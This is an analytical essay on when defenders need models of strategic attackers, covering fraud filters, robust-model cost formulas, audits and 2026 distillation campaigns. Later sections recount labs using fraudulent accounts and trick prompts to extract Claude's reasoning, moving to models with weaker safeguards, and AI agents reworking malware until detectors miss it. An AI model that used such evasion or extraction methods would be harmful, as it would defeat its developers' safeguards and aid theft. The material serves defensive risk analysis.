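# When a Model of the Attacker Is Unnecessary, and How to Validate One Without Industry Data

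## What an adversary model is and what it means to do without one

Banks and card companies screen payments with fraud filters. A fraud filter is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, trained on past payments whose outcomes are known. Its builders can refit it as investigators label new cases, or they can predict how fraudsters will respond to different filters and choose the one that does best after fraudsters respond. People who protect inboxes, computer networks and airports face the same choice. Research on it spans machine learning, game theory and risk analysis, which sometimes use different terms for the same things.

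*FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening orders, follows the fit-and-refit design. It combines several classifiers and updates the weight on each one as newly labelled orders arrive, and it can count some labels, such as recent ones, more than others. Its designers know that fraudsters try to game the system, but the weights are adjusted using orders already placed. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) builds the criminal's reaction into the design, using a model of a regulator who freezes suspicious accounts. The criminal guesses that the threshold for freezing is the lowest risk score among the accounts already frozen. To stay under it, the criminal can split transfers, change their timing, route them through other intermediaries or abandon an account for a new one. Each of these burdens the criminal more the further it departs from their preferred way of working.

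### Attackers who react and attackers who do not

A strategic adversary is an attacker who considers the defence when choosing what to do and changes course when the defence changes. A non-strategic threat is a source of attacks whose rate and form do not depend on what the defender does. The term "non-strategic" is a little misleading, because such an attacker can still be clever. A gang that buys ten thousand card numbers and runs each one through the same script may have planned for months. But if a stricter filter would not change the script, the bank can treat the gang as a non-strategic threat, much as an insurer treats hail.

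Attackers also adapt to different degrees. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) simulates attacks on a spam filter and varies how often spammers revise their tricks while one version of the filter is in use. One round represents a static or slow attacker, and five rounds represent the most adaptive. Real fraudsters are presumably a mixture, so it is useful to estimate how much of the fraud would adapt, and how soon.

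Incoming data change for many reasons unrelated to the filter. Shoppers change their habits in December, and a new payment app brings in new customers. Adversarial drift is the part of the change that attackers cause by adapting. Refitting handles ordinary drift reasonably well, but *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that learners built for drifting data allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. Adversarial drift can also be hard to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that when fraudsters imitate legitimate payments, the overall distribution of payments stays the same while the filter gets steadily worse. A bank that monitors only incoming payments will not notice the problem until the fraud reports arrive.

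### Adversary models, threat models, robust models and red teams

An adversary model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and costs, and how the attacker chooses, in enough detail to predict attacks. A threat model lists only the goals, knowledge and abilities that a defence should cover, and does not predict which attacks anyone will choose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems along these lines. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairly concrete threat model for card fraud. The fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to pass as genuine, needs a stolen or cloned card for each attempt, and cannot see some of the fraud filter's inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a given terminal. This describes what a fraudster could do, but it takes an adversary model to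 predict whether someone holding a stolen card will try one payment of €900, try six of €100, or sell the card.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The main attacks are evasion (altering an input to get a wrong output), poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model theft (copying a model using its outputs). Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the main concern in card fraud, because even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to skew a large payment processor's training data.

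A robust model is trained to stay accurate when someone deliberately alters its inputs, and it usually loses some ordinary accuracy as a result. Robust training differs from refitting on new data. Operators retrain malware detectors periodically as malicious software evolves, but according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), none of the continual-learning methods for doing so addresses robustness to deliberate alteration. Robust training also doesn't require a detailed model of the adversary. It needs a limit on how far an attacker can alter an input, but not an account of what attackers want or what resources an alteration takes.

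Red teaming means hiring people to attack the system. A red team finds holes, and what it tries may suggest how real attackers think, but its report describes only what those particular people did. Its work can still be evidence about a model. CAOE, a homeland-security research centre at Arizona State University, has a project that uses red teams to check models of adversary behaviour, because historical data alone leave out tactics nobody has yet used.

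### Four kinds of adversary model, applied to one filter

An example with invented figures shows how the main kinds of adversary model differ. A fraudster with a stolen card has three options. A single payment of €900 gets past the bank's filter 20% of the time, for an expected take of €180. A series of smaller payments totalling €600 gets through half the time, for an expected take of €300. A single payment of €100 always gets through. The bank refunds its customers, so it loses whatever the fraudster takes. It is considering a tighter rule that would let only 20% of the series through, cutting the expected take from them to €120.

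A worst-case model assumes that the attacker does whatever hurts the defender most, within the limits set by the threat model. Here, the attacker would make the series of payments under the old rule, for a loss of €300 per stolen card, and the single large payment under the new one, for a loss of €180. Adversarial training, the usual method for making robust models, has the same form. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes it as minimising a model's error under the worst alteration of the data that stays inside a set boundary. The defender needs no information about anyone's motives. The drawback is a pessimistic and expensive defence against opponents who are often less ruthless or less calculating than the model assumes, a criticism that Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) make of game-theoretic solutions more generally in *Adversarial Risk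 Analysis (Overview)*.

Game-theoretic models give the attacker goals. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first, and the attacker observes the defence and picks the best reply. A Stackelberg game fits the fraud filter fairly well, since the filter is in place before the fraudster starts to probe it. In the example, the attacker's best reply is also the bank's worst case, because the bank loses exactly what the fraudster gains. The two differ when the sides value things differently, for instance if the bank pays a fee on each refund for a series of small payments and the fraudster doesn't receive that fee.

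Dalvi and colleagues started the study of adversarial classification with a game of this sort, played between a spam filter and a spammer. The spammer pays for each message feature he changes and earns a fixed amount for each spam that gets through. For each message, he finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than the message would earn. To account for these changes, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as the one it received, and compares the total with the probability that an honest sender wrote it.

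They tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the simulated spammer added up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the same filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. These effects are large, but the simulated spammer followed exactly the plan that the adversary-aware filter assumed, and both sides knew the costs. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct adversary model helps, but gives no evidence that real spammers behave this way.

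They also did not compute an equilibrium. The number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features that the calculation is infeasible in general, and an equilibrium assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they called highly unrealistic. Instead, they gave each side one move. When they let the word-adding version continue for more moves, it never settled. Words that the spammer added as camouflage stopped indicating legitimate email, so the spammer stopped using them, and they then began to indicate legitimate email again. The filter's performance alternated between two values as a result. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how an attacker might learn enough about it to construct an attack.

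Behavioural models drop the perfect attacker. The best known in security work is quantal response, in which attackers choose better options more often but not always. If option *i* has expected value *U<sub>i</sub>* to the attacker, the chance of choosing it is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker finds the best one. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows without limit the attacker becomes the perfect optimiser of game theory. Because λ multiplies *U*, its value means something only relative to the units of *U*. With the fraudster's take in hundreds of euros and λ = 1, the example comes out like this:

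| Option | Expected take, old rule | Share of fraudsters | Expected take, new rule | Share of fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of €900 | €180 | 21.0% | €180 | 50.0% |
| Series worth €600 | €300 | 69.6% | €120 | 27.5% |
| One payment of €100 | €100 | 9.4% | €100 | 22.5% |

The average loss per stolen card falls from €256 to €146. Someone who fitted a model to the old fraud and assumed the mix would stay the same would forecast €131. Fraudsters win back the €15 difference by changing the mix.

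Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested the model on people recruited online. Each player chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that three were guarded and seeing each gate's reward, penalty and chance of being guarded. Guard schedules designed against a quantal attacker did better for the defender than those from the previous leading method. The players were volunteers who saw the odds on a screen, so their situation was very different from that of a fraudster guessing at a hidden threshold.

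Quantal response may be useful even to a defender who doubts that attackers behave that way. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, placed decoys in two model computer networks and compared plans made against a quantal attacker with plans made against a perfect one. The quantal plans did better in all 144 scenarios in which the planner's model of the attacker was wrong, by 46% to 175%. Most of the gain came from avoiding a weakness in the standard Stackelberg solution and had little to do with human error. The standard solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between two targets will choose the one that is better for the defender. Optimal defences tend to produce such ties, and an attacker who splits evenly between tied targets is enough to spoil the plan. All the attackers in the study were simulated, but the weakness is mathematical and does not depend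 on who attacks.

### Adversarial risk analysis

The fourth kind, adversarial risk analysis, is a Bayesian method. The defender looks at the problem from the attacker's side and puts probability distributions on everything about the attacker that the defender does not know. The steps are:

1. Write down the attacker's decision problem: the options, what each would gain and cost, and how likely the attacker thinks each is to succeed.
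2. Replace each unknown quantity with a probability distribution, from data where there are any and from expert judgment elsewhere.
3. Draw one value from every distribution, which gives one fully specified attacker, and find the best attack for that attacker.
4. Repeat this *K* times. The estimated probability of an attack is the number of draws in which it came out best, divided by *K*.
5. Choose the defence with the highest expected utility against those probabilities.

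When the attacker can observe the defence, the probabilities depend on it, so the simulation has to run for each candidate. Writing π(*a* | *d*) for the probability of attack *a* under defence *d*, and *u*(*d*, *a*) for the defender's utility, the last step is

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a \pi(a \mid d)\, u(d, a)$$

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied the method to classifiers. Their motivating case was fraud, where fraudsters learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller ones. The bank does not know what a successful fraud is worth to the fraudster, what it costs to disguise a payment, or how likely the fraudster thinks detection is. It represents each unknown with a distribution, and centres the one for the fraudster's perceived chance of detection on the filter's own estimate. If splitting the payment were the fraudster's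 best option in 640 of 1,000 draws from these distributions, the bank would put the chance of splitting at 64%. The filter then weighs the possible originals of each payment, as the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues does, but assigns a probability to every disguise. If both sides knew each other's payoffs, all of those probabilities would be 0 or 1, and the method would reduce to the earlier game.

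Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty concerns chance outcomes, such as whether a payment gets through once both sides' choices are fixed. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the fraudster's values, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty concerns how the fraudster makes decisions, whether by careful optimisation, by habit or by copying what worked for a friend. Concept uncertainty is awkward to handle because it is doubt about which model to use, so simulating more draws from a single model does not reduce it.

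Modeling the fraudster can also lead to a regress, because his best choice depends on what he expects the bank to do, which may depend on what he thinks the bank expects of him. In practice, analysts stop when they lack the information to model another level, and Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people seldom reasoned more than two levels deep. They acknowledge that every version of the method takes considerable work and that π is the hardest quantity to obtain.

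### What it means to validate such a model

Verification checks whether the code and mathematics do what the modeller intended. Validation checks the model against the world, or against the decisions it is meant to support. A simulation of fraudsters can pass verification and still not resemble any real card thief. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) treats validity as relative to a purpose. A model may be accurate enough for one question and useless for another, so the modeller should set the required accuracy before starting to build the model or very soon after. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) likewise ties accuracy to a "specific intended use" in the definition it applies to its own simulations.

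Three things about an adversary model can be checked. One is its assumptions, and Sargent calls checking them conceptual validation. For the fraud filter, this means asking whether fraudsters notice which payments fail, and whether they care about the expected take or mostly about not losing the card. *In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2016) raises similar questions about models of terrorists, most of which assume that terrorists are fully rational and have constant, ordered preferences.

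Another is predicted behaviour, which Sargent's operational validation tests. The quantal model above predicts that the tighter rule will cut the share of payment series from about 70% to 27.5% and raise the share of single large payments from 21% to 50%. A bank that introduces the rule can count both and compare the shares with these predictions. Agreement would not prove the assumptions right, since different accounts of how fraudsters think can predict the same shift.

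The remaining target is the decision that the model leads to. Lathrop and Ezell (2016), in *Validation in the Absence of Observed Events*, which deals with terrorism using weapons of mass destruction, redefine validation as testing how well a model can inform the people who must decide. The fraud example shows why this can be the easier test to pass. Suppose the tighter rule also turns away honest customers, at a cost of €50 per stolen card. Before that cost, the forecast saving per card is €125 if the fraud mix is assumed to stay fixed and €110 under the quantal model. Both forecasts favour tightening the rule, so the difference between them doesn't affect the decision. If the cost is €118 instead, only the fixed-mix forecast favours tightening. If the quantal model is right, a bank that tightens then loses €8 per stolen card. This is its regret, the extra loss from its decision compared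 with the best decision for the attacker it really faces. The total regret over a year also depends on the attack rate *p*, the share of all payments that are attacks.

### Leaving the attacker out is a claim about attackers

The bank that fits a model to past fraud and refits it is still making an assumption about the attacker. In the notation of adversarial risk analysis, it assumes that π(*a* | *d*) is the same for every defence *d* it is considering, so the fraud will look the same whatever filter it installs. For this reason, Banks and colleagues treat the non-strategic opponent as one attacker model among several. The defender still needs a probability for each attack, but takes it from historical data or expert opinion, whereas the other models derive it from the attacker's reasoning. The assumption that attackers don't respond to the defence therefore needs evidence, and terrorism-risk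 analysts have argued over it at length.

A good fit to past fraud is weak evidence of how attackers would respond to a new defence. Records that a bank collected under one unchanging filter contain no variation in *d*, so a fraudster who would react strongly to a new rule looks the same in them as one who would not react at all. Telling the two apart requires changing the defence and observing what happens, finding a case in which another defender did so, or having independent grounds for thinking that attackers cannot or will not respond.

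Lunghi and colleagues list several such grounds for card fraud. Every probe of the filter risks a card that the fraudster paid for. Investigators may block a card some time after a payment goes through, so the fraudster learns little from an early success. The filter's decision also depends on each card's own history, and the filter keeps changing as the bank refits it. A poor fraudster with a handful of cards may never learn enough to adapt, but one with a very large supply could get around most of these obstacles by using each card once. They say that how many cards this takes is an open research question.

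If the bank underestimates the threat, it is vulnerable to the first effective attack, and if it overestimates the threat, it keeps raising false alarms and missing ordinary fraud. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the first risk from malware detection. An "adversary unaware" classifier sorted programs into four types with 69% accuracy on untouched data. Accuracy fell to 53% when a simulated attacker could alter one of a program's 76 features, and to 42% when the attacker could alter four. These results show how far accuracy can fall under this kind of attack, but not how often anyone will attempt one.

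Zhuang, Bier and Guikema (2016), in *Introductions to Adversary Behavior*, found that few if any models of intelligent attackers had been validated, because the data were too sparse. A defender who distrusts an elaborate model for that reason, and instead assumes that attackers will not react, has usually chosen a simpler model that also lacks validation data.

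## Calculating whether defending against attacks pays

A defender with no validated model of the attacker can still calculate how many attacks would make a defence worth its price. If that is far more attacks than anyone could plausibly be making, it doesn't much matter how attackers think. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses a small cost model to assess whether a company should replace an ordinary machine-learning model with a robust one, and advises most companies against it. The paper's algebra has some errors that matter when attacks are expensive, and the answer depends heavily on an attack rate that few companies know.

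### The break-even point

The ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and the robust model has accuracy *A* − *z*, so *z* is the accuracy the company gives up by switching. An ordinary error costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and an error on an attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. The attack rate *p* counts only inputs that someone has altered to fool the model. A fraudster who uses a stolen card and does nothing to disguise the payment counts as an ordinary case.

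Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equations, the robust model gets attacks right as often as it gets anything else right. The expected cost per prediction is then

$$\text{ordinary model: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust model: } c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Subtracting one from the other, the robust model saves *c<sub>a</sub>p*(*A* − *z*) on attacks and loses *c<sub>n</sub>*(1 − *p*)*z* on everything else. The company breaks even when these are equal:

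$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z^* = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

Here *z*\* is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. If both kinds of error cost the same, *z*\* = *Ap*. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and an attack rate of 1%, the company can give up 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must reach 94.05%. Raff and colleagues get the same figure, but their general equation is missing a factor of *z* in one term. The mistake doesn't affect their example, but it is serious in other cases, such as when an attack error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. The correct tolerable loss is then 47.7 points, but the published equation gives about minus 5, which would rule out a robust model when it is most valuable.

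The tolerable loss for a model that is 95% accurate, in percentage points, varies like this:

| Attack rate | Attack error costs the same | Costs 10 times as much | Costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

Over most of the table, a tenfold error in either the attack rate or the cost ratio causes a nearly tenfold error in the tolerable loss. Raff and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and they think the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. When a lender's model approves a bad loan by ordinary error, the borrower may repay it or a court may compel repayment, but an attacker may already have sent the money to a country that won't help recover it. Their 94.05% example is therefore a hard test for robustness, and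 a company shouldn't take it as typical.

The largest entries also need care, because a tolerable loss of 47.7 points means accepting a model that is right 47.3% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The arithmetic is correct, assuming every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, but a company in that position should also consider other options, such as having people check the cases. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the model makes. For a fraud filter, blocking an honest customer and missing an undisguised fraud both count as ordinary errors, though they rarely cost the same.

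Training the robust model costs extra as well. If the extra cost is *D* and the company makes *N* predictions before it replaces the model, the robust model pays for itself when

$$N\left[c_a\,p\,(A-z) - c_n(1-p)\,z\right] > D$$

The published version of this condition has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the equal-cost result that Raff and colleagues derive from it is correct. Suppose that every error costs €10, the attack rate is 1%, and robust training lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. The robust model then saves 4.5 cents per prediction, so it would have to make about 22 million predictions to recover an extra €1 million. A payment company handling a million payments a day would reach that number in about three weeks, but a small lender might never reach it. Raff and colleagues, citing research from 2018, say robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing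 as ordinary training. A company that retrains every quarter pays for that extra computing four times a year.

They also remark that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and they count this against robust training because it would make such a model even worse. But the formula implies the opposite. Attacks on the ordinary model succeed however accurate it is, while the robust model classifies them correctly at the rate *A* − *z*. For a given *z*, a higher *A* therefore means that the robust model stops more attacks. At equal costs and an attack rate of 1%, robust training pays if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 points for a model with 95% accuracy, but by less than 0.60 points for one with 60%. The case against robust models therefore has to rest on the accuracy they lose and on the attack rate being low.

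### Auditing to limit the attack rate

Random audits can put an upper bound on the attack rate without a model of the attacker. The company picks cases at random and has someone carefully establish the right answer for each. Raff and colleagues recommend the practice to everyone, including companies that aren't worried about attacks.

If the attack rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no attacks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So a company that audits *n* cases and finds no attacks can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If it finds one attack, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

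To find out how many audits are enough, the company solves the break-even condition for the attack rate:

$$p^* = \frac{c_n\,z}{c_n\,z + c_a\,(A-z)}$$

Companies with more to lose from an attack need more evidence that attacks are rare before they can rule out robust training. Suppose that robust training would reduce accuracy from 95% to 94%. If all errors cost the same, the break-even attack rate is 1.05%, and about 285 clean audits are enough to show that the robust model isn't worth having. At €5 per audit, that costs roughly €1,400. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as any other error, the break-even rate is about 0.011%, and the company needs about 28,000 clean audits, which cost roughly €141,000.

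The 3/*n* limit assumes that auditors recognise every attack in the cases they check. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, and if attackers imitate honest cases perfectly, a clean audit provides no evidence that attacks are rare. Often an auditor can tell that the model was wrong but not whether anyone caused the error. The total number of errors is still an upper limit on the number of successful attacks, but a loose one. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 1,400 ordinary errors in 28,000 cases, so three attacks would not noticeably change the total.

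Audits also cover only the period in which the company took the sample. A fraudster could discover a weakness the week after a clean quarter. Continued auditing helps the company notice an attack sooner, but it can't rule out future attacks.

Some attacks don't cause errors. Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers wants those answers to be correct, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal the attack. Raff and colleagues suggest looking at customers as well as predictions. Their example is a user of a translation service who appears to live in France but sends requests in many language pairs, none of which includes French. This combination is odd even though each request looks normal.

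### Nine kinds of attack

Raff and colleagues also estimate the quantities in their model for nine situations: three types of attack at each of three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model under attack and has a copy of its training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers. One of the attack types, "inversion", covers both extracting private training data from a model and copying the model itself.

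| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (*p* near 0) | Unrealistic (*p* near 0) | Impractical (*p* near 0) |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable (*p* low) | Solvable (*p* low) | Impractical (*p* near 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (*p* low) | Realistic (*p* medium) | Impractical (*p* near 0) |

They call an attack unrealistic if it is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent, impractical if it requires so much information that the attacker would be better off doing something else, and solvable if it has a good remedy other than a robust model. They consider a robust model an important defence only for the two realistic entries.

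They have sensible reasons for these ratings. Someone with enough access to a hospital's computers to alter a scan undetected and fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. Attackers with partial knowledge also do much worse than laboratory results suggest. Raff and colleagues cite research in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They also cite studies in which poisoning often failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker.

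Still, the entries are judgements, as they acknowledge, and none is based on a measured attack rate. This matters most in the poisoning row, where they multiply a rate near zero by a large cost and get a risk near zero. Whether that is right depends on how close the rate is to zero. At a cost ratio of 100, raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the tolerable loss from about one point to nearly nine.

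The table also describes the average company. Raff and colleagues say that governments, banks and firms whose models go into other companies' products face an especially high risk and should make robustness a primary concern. A bank's fraud team therefore has little reason to be reassured by the table.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, tried to make such ratings depend less on one person's judgement. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about the system and a particular kind of attacker. Software combines the answers with success rates from published research and ranks the possible attacks by risk. They tested the method on six systems and report that the results agreed closely with analysis by experts in adversarial machine learning. This should at least make ratings more consistent. But agreement with experts doesn't show that the ratings match what attackers do,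 and published success rates measure how well an attack works when somebody tries it, not how often anybody tries it.

### Model theft in 2026

Raff and colleagues were especially doubtful about model theft. They asked why a thief wouldn't build a model instead, since a stolen one is at best as good as the original and the thief would always stay behind its owner. They noted that open-source developers reproduced much of the ability of one of OpenAI's early GPT language models, which Microsoft had licensed for $1 billion, and released the result for free about a year later. In their view, theft makes sense only when it takes obviously less effort than building an equivalent model.

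Defending leading language models against distillation seems to pay. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can also distil them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, distillation gives a competitor powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

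Other developers had similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' answers.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger numbers from campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Moonshot accounted for 23 million over the same months, and DeepSeek for 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

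These counts come from Anthropic, which is the accuser and also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. But the US government has made much the same accusation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying American models. It names six firms, five of which are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these firms' development strategy, and say it significantly shortens development and reduces the cost of training. If they are right, building a model independently was not easier than copying one.

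The rating of "solvable" has also held up poorly for these companies. Raff and colleagues mainly had in mind differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that outsiders can't work out what any one person's data contributed, but they acknowledge that it can only slow the copying of a model. Google says it recognised the campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic bans accounts, runs classifiers that look for copying, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, yet it recorded far more copying in the summer than in February. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States will win this contest.

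The rating of *p* as "low" is harder to judge because even 151 million exchanges could be a small share of Claude's traffic, and nobody can turn that count into an attack rate without the total. The damage from copying also depends much more on how many useful answers the copier gets than on their share of the traffic. A formula that assigns a fixed cost to each mistaken prediction doesn't fit this kind of attack.

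None of this shows that an average company should worry about model theft. A retailer's sales forecaster isn't worth creating thousands of fake accounts to copy. A robust model wouldn't have helped the laboratories either, since Claude was giving the copiers correct answers. The advice against robust models still holds here, but the claim that theft isn't worth the trouble is wrong, at least for the most valuable models.

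### When the attack rate depends on the defence

The main objection to the cost model is that it uses the same attack rate *p* for the ordinary and the robust model. If attackers are strategic, they will attack more when the model is easy to fool, and some will give up or go elsewhere when it isn't. A company that audits its ordinary model learns only that model's attack rate.

If an error on an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the attack rate under the robust model doesn't affect the comparison, because that model is wrong equally often on attacks and on everything else. If errors on attacks cost more, the attack rate can change the decision. Suppose the ordinary model's accuracy is 95%, the attack rate is 0.1%, and an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. A company that assumes a fixed attack rate would accept a loss of at most 8.6 percentage points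 of accuracy, so it would reject a robust model that loses 9. But if that model would deter every attacker, its expected cost per prediction would be 0.140 times the cost of an ordinary error, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary model, and the company should buy it.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let the attacker decide whether to attack. In the version of their game that they analyse in detail, the defender chooses between an ordinary and a robust model, and the attacker chooses between attacking and leaving the inputs alone. Neither sees the other's choice first. Each attempt costs the attacker *O*, a success earns *R*<sub>+</sub>, and a failure costs a further *R*<sub>−</sub>, for instance through punishment. Attacking pays if the chance of success is greater than

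$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

For example, if an attempt costs €30, a success earns €100 and failures go unpunished, μ is 0.3. The attacker would attack a model that lets 90% of attacks through, but not a robust one that lets through 20%. When the robust model deters attacks in this way and the attacker can reach enough inputs, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Attacks are then just frequent enough that the defender has no preference between the models. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters much in practice, because a small change by either side upsets it.

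They expect μ to be close to zero in reality, because altering an input costs little and attackers are rarely punished. A rational attacker will then attack whenever there is even a slight chance of success, and will alter as many inputs as possible. The most influential quantity in the game is therefore *r*<sub>max</sub>, the largest share of inputs that an attacker can alter. If the attacker alters that share against either model, *p* equals *r*<sub>max</sub> whichever model the defender chooses, so the attack rate is again fixed.

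The defender's side of the game is more realistic than in the formula of Raff and colleagues, because it uses measured success rates for attacks. Let Δ<sub>acc</sub> be the ordinary model's advantage in accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Δ<sub>rob</sub> the robust model's advantage on altered ones. With equal error costs and equal running costs, the defender should stay with the ordinary model when

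$$r_{\max} \le \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

If the ordinary model fails on every attack and the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else, the right-hand side becomes *z*/*A*, the equal-cost result from before. Actual robust models are not that good. Samsinger and colleagues used published results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, in which adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculated that the robust model was worthwhile only if more than about 17% of the pictures were attacks. Raff and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 8.3%, because it assumes robust training works much better than it did. A second set of published models gave a threshold of about 10%.

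Samsinger and colleagues say *r*<sub>max</sub> could be as low as 1% in practice, and a defender might then sensibly use the ordinary model even against someone who always attacks. This conclusion depends on their assumption that an error on an attack does no more harm than any other error. If it does 100 times as much harm, the 17% threshold falls to about 0.2%, and at 1% the defender should choose the robust model. They list the assumption of equal harm among the simplifications open to discussion, but here it determines which model the defender should choose. The 10% and 17% figures are also for particular image models from the late 2010s, so a defender today should put current accuracy figures into the formula.

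The defender can't work out *r*<sub>max</sub> from the game. Samsinger and colleagues point out that in practice neither side knows it. A bank might estimate it from the number of stolen cards in circulation or the number of accounts one person can open, but it would need to know something about attackers to do so.

The copying campaigns of 2026 are good evidence that some attackers respond to defences. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. One laboratory sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each using a different trick to extract Claude's reasoning, then ran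 a larger campaign with the tricks that had worked. In the February report, Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours.

So a model's own safeguards can reduce the attack rate on it, and another model's safeguards can increase it. Zhipu's change of target reduced the attacks on Fable, but the copying continued. A regulator adding up the benefits of better defences across an industry would overestimate the total if it counted attacks that moved elsewhere as prevented.

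### Whether attacks have become cheaper

Raff and colleagues expected the case for robust models to grow stronger as companies close the easier routes of attack, because fooling the model would eventually take the least effort. They therefore advised companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Since then, AI tools have also made attacks easier.

Anthropic concludes from the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. A political activist with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state spy each ran sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one theft from a software supplier, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens,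 covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

The case closest to evasion involves a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents tested its malicious programs against security products, then modified and rebuilt any that were detected until they passed. Defenders used to make more work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool, because someone had to write a new one. Anthropic thinks this advantage may now have reversed.

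Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. Most are general computer break-ins and have little to do with fooling a classifier. Anthropic also doesn't report what the attacks cost. The evidence that attackers need less skill and labour is fairly strong, but it provides no figure for a break-even formula.

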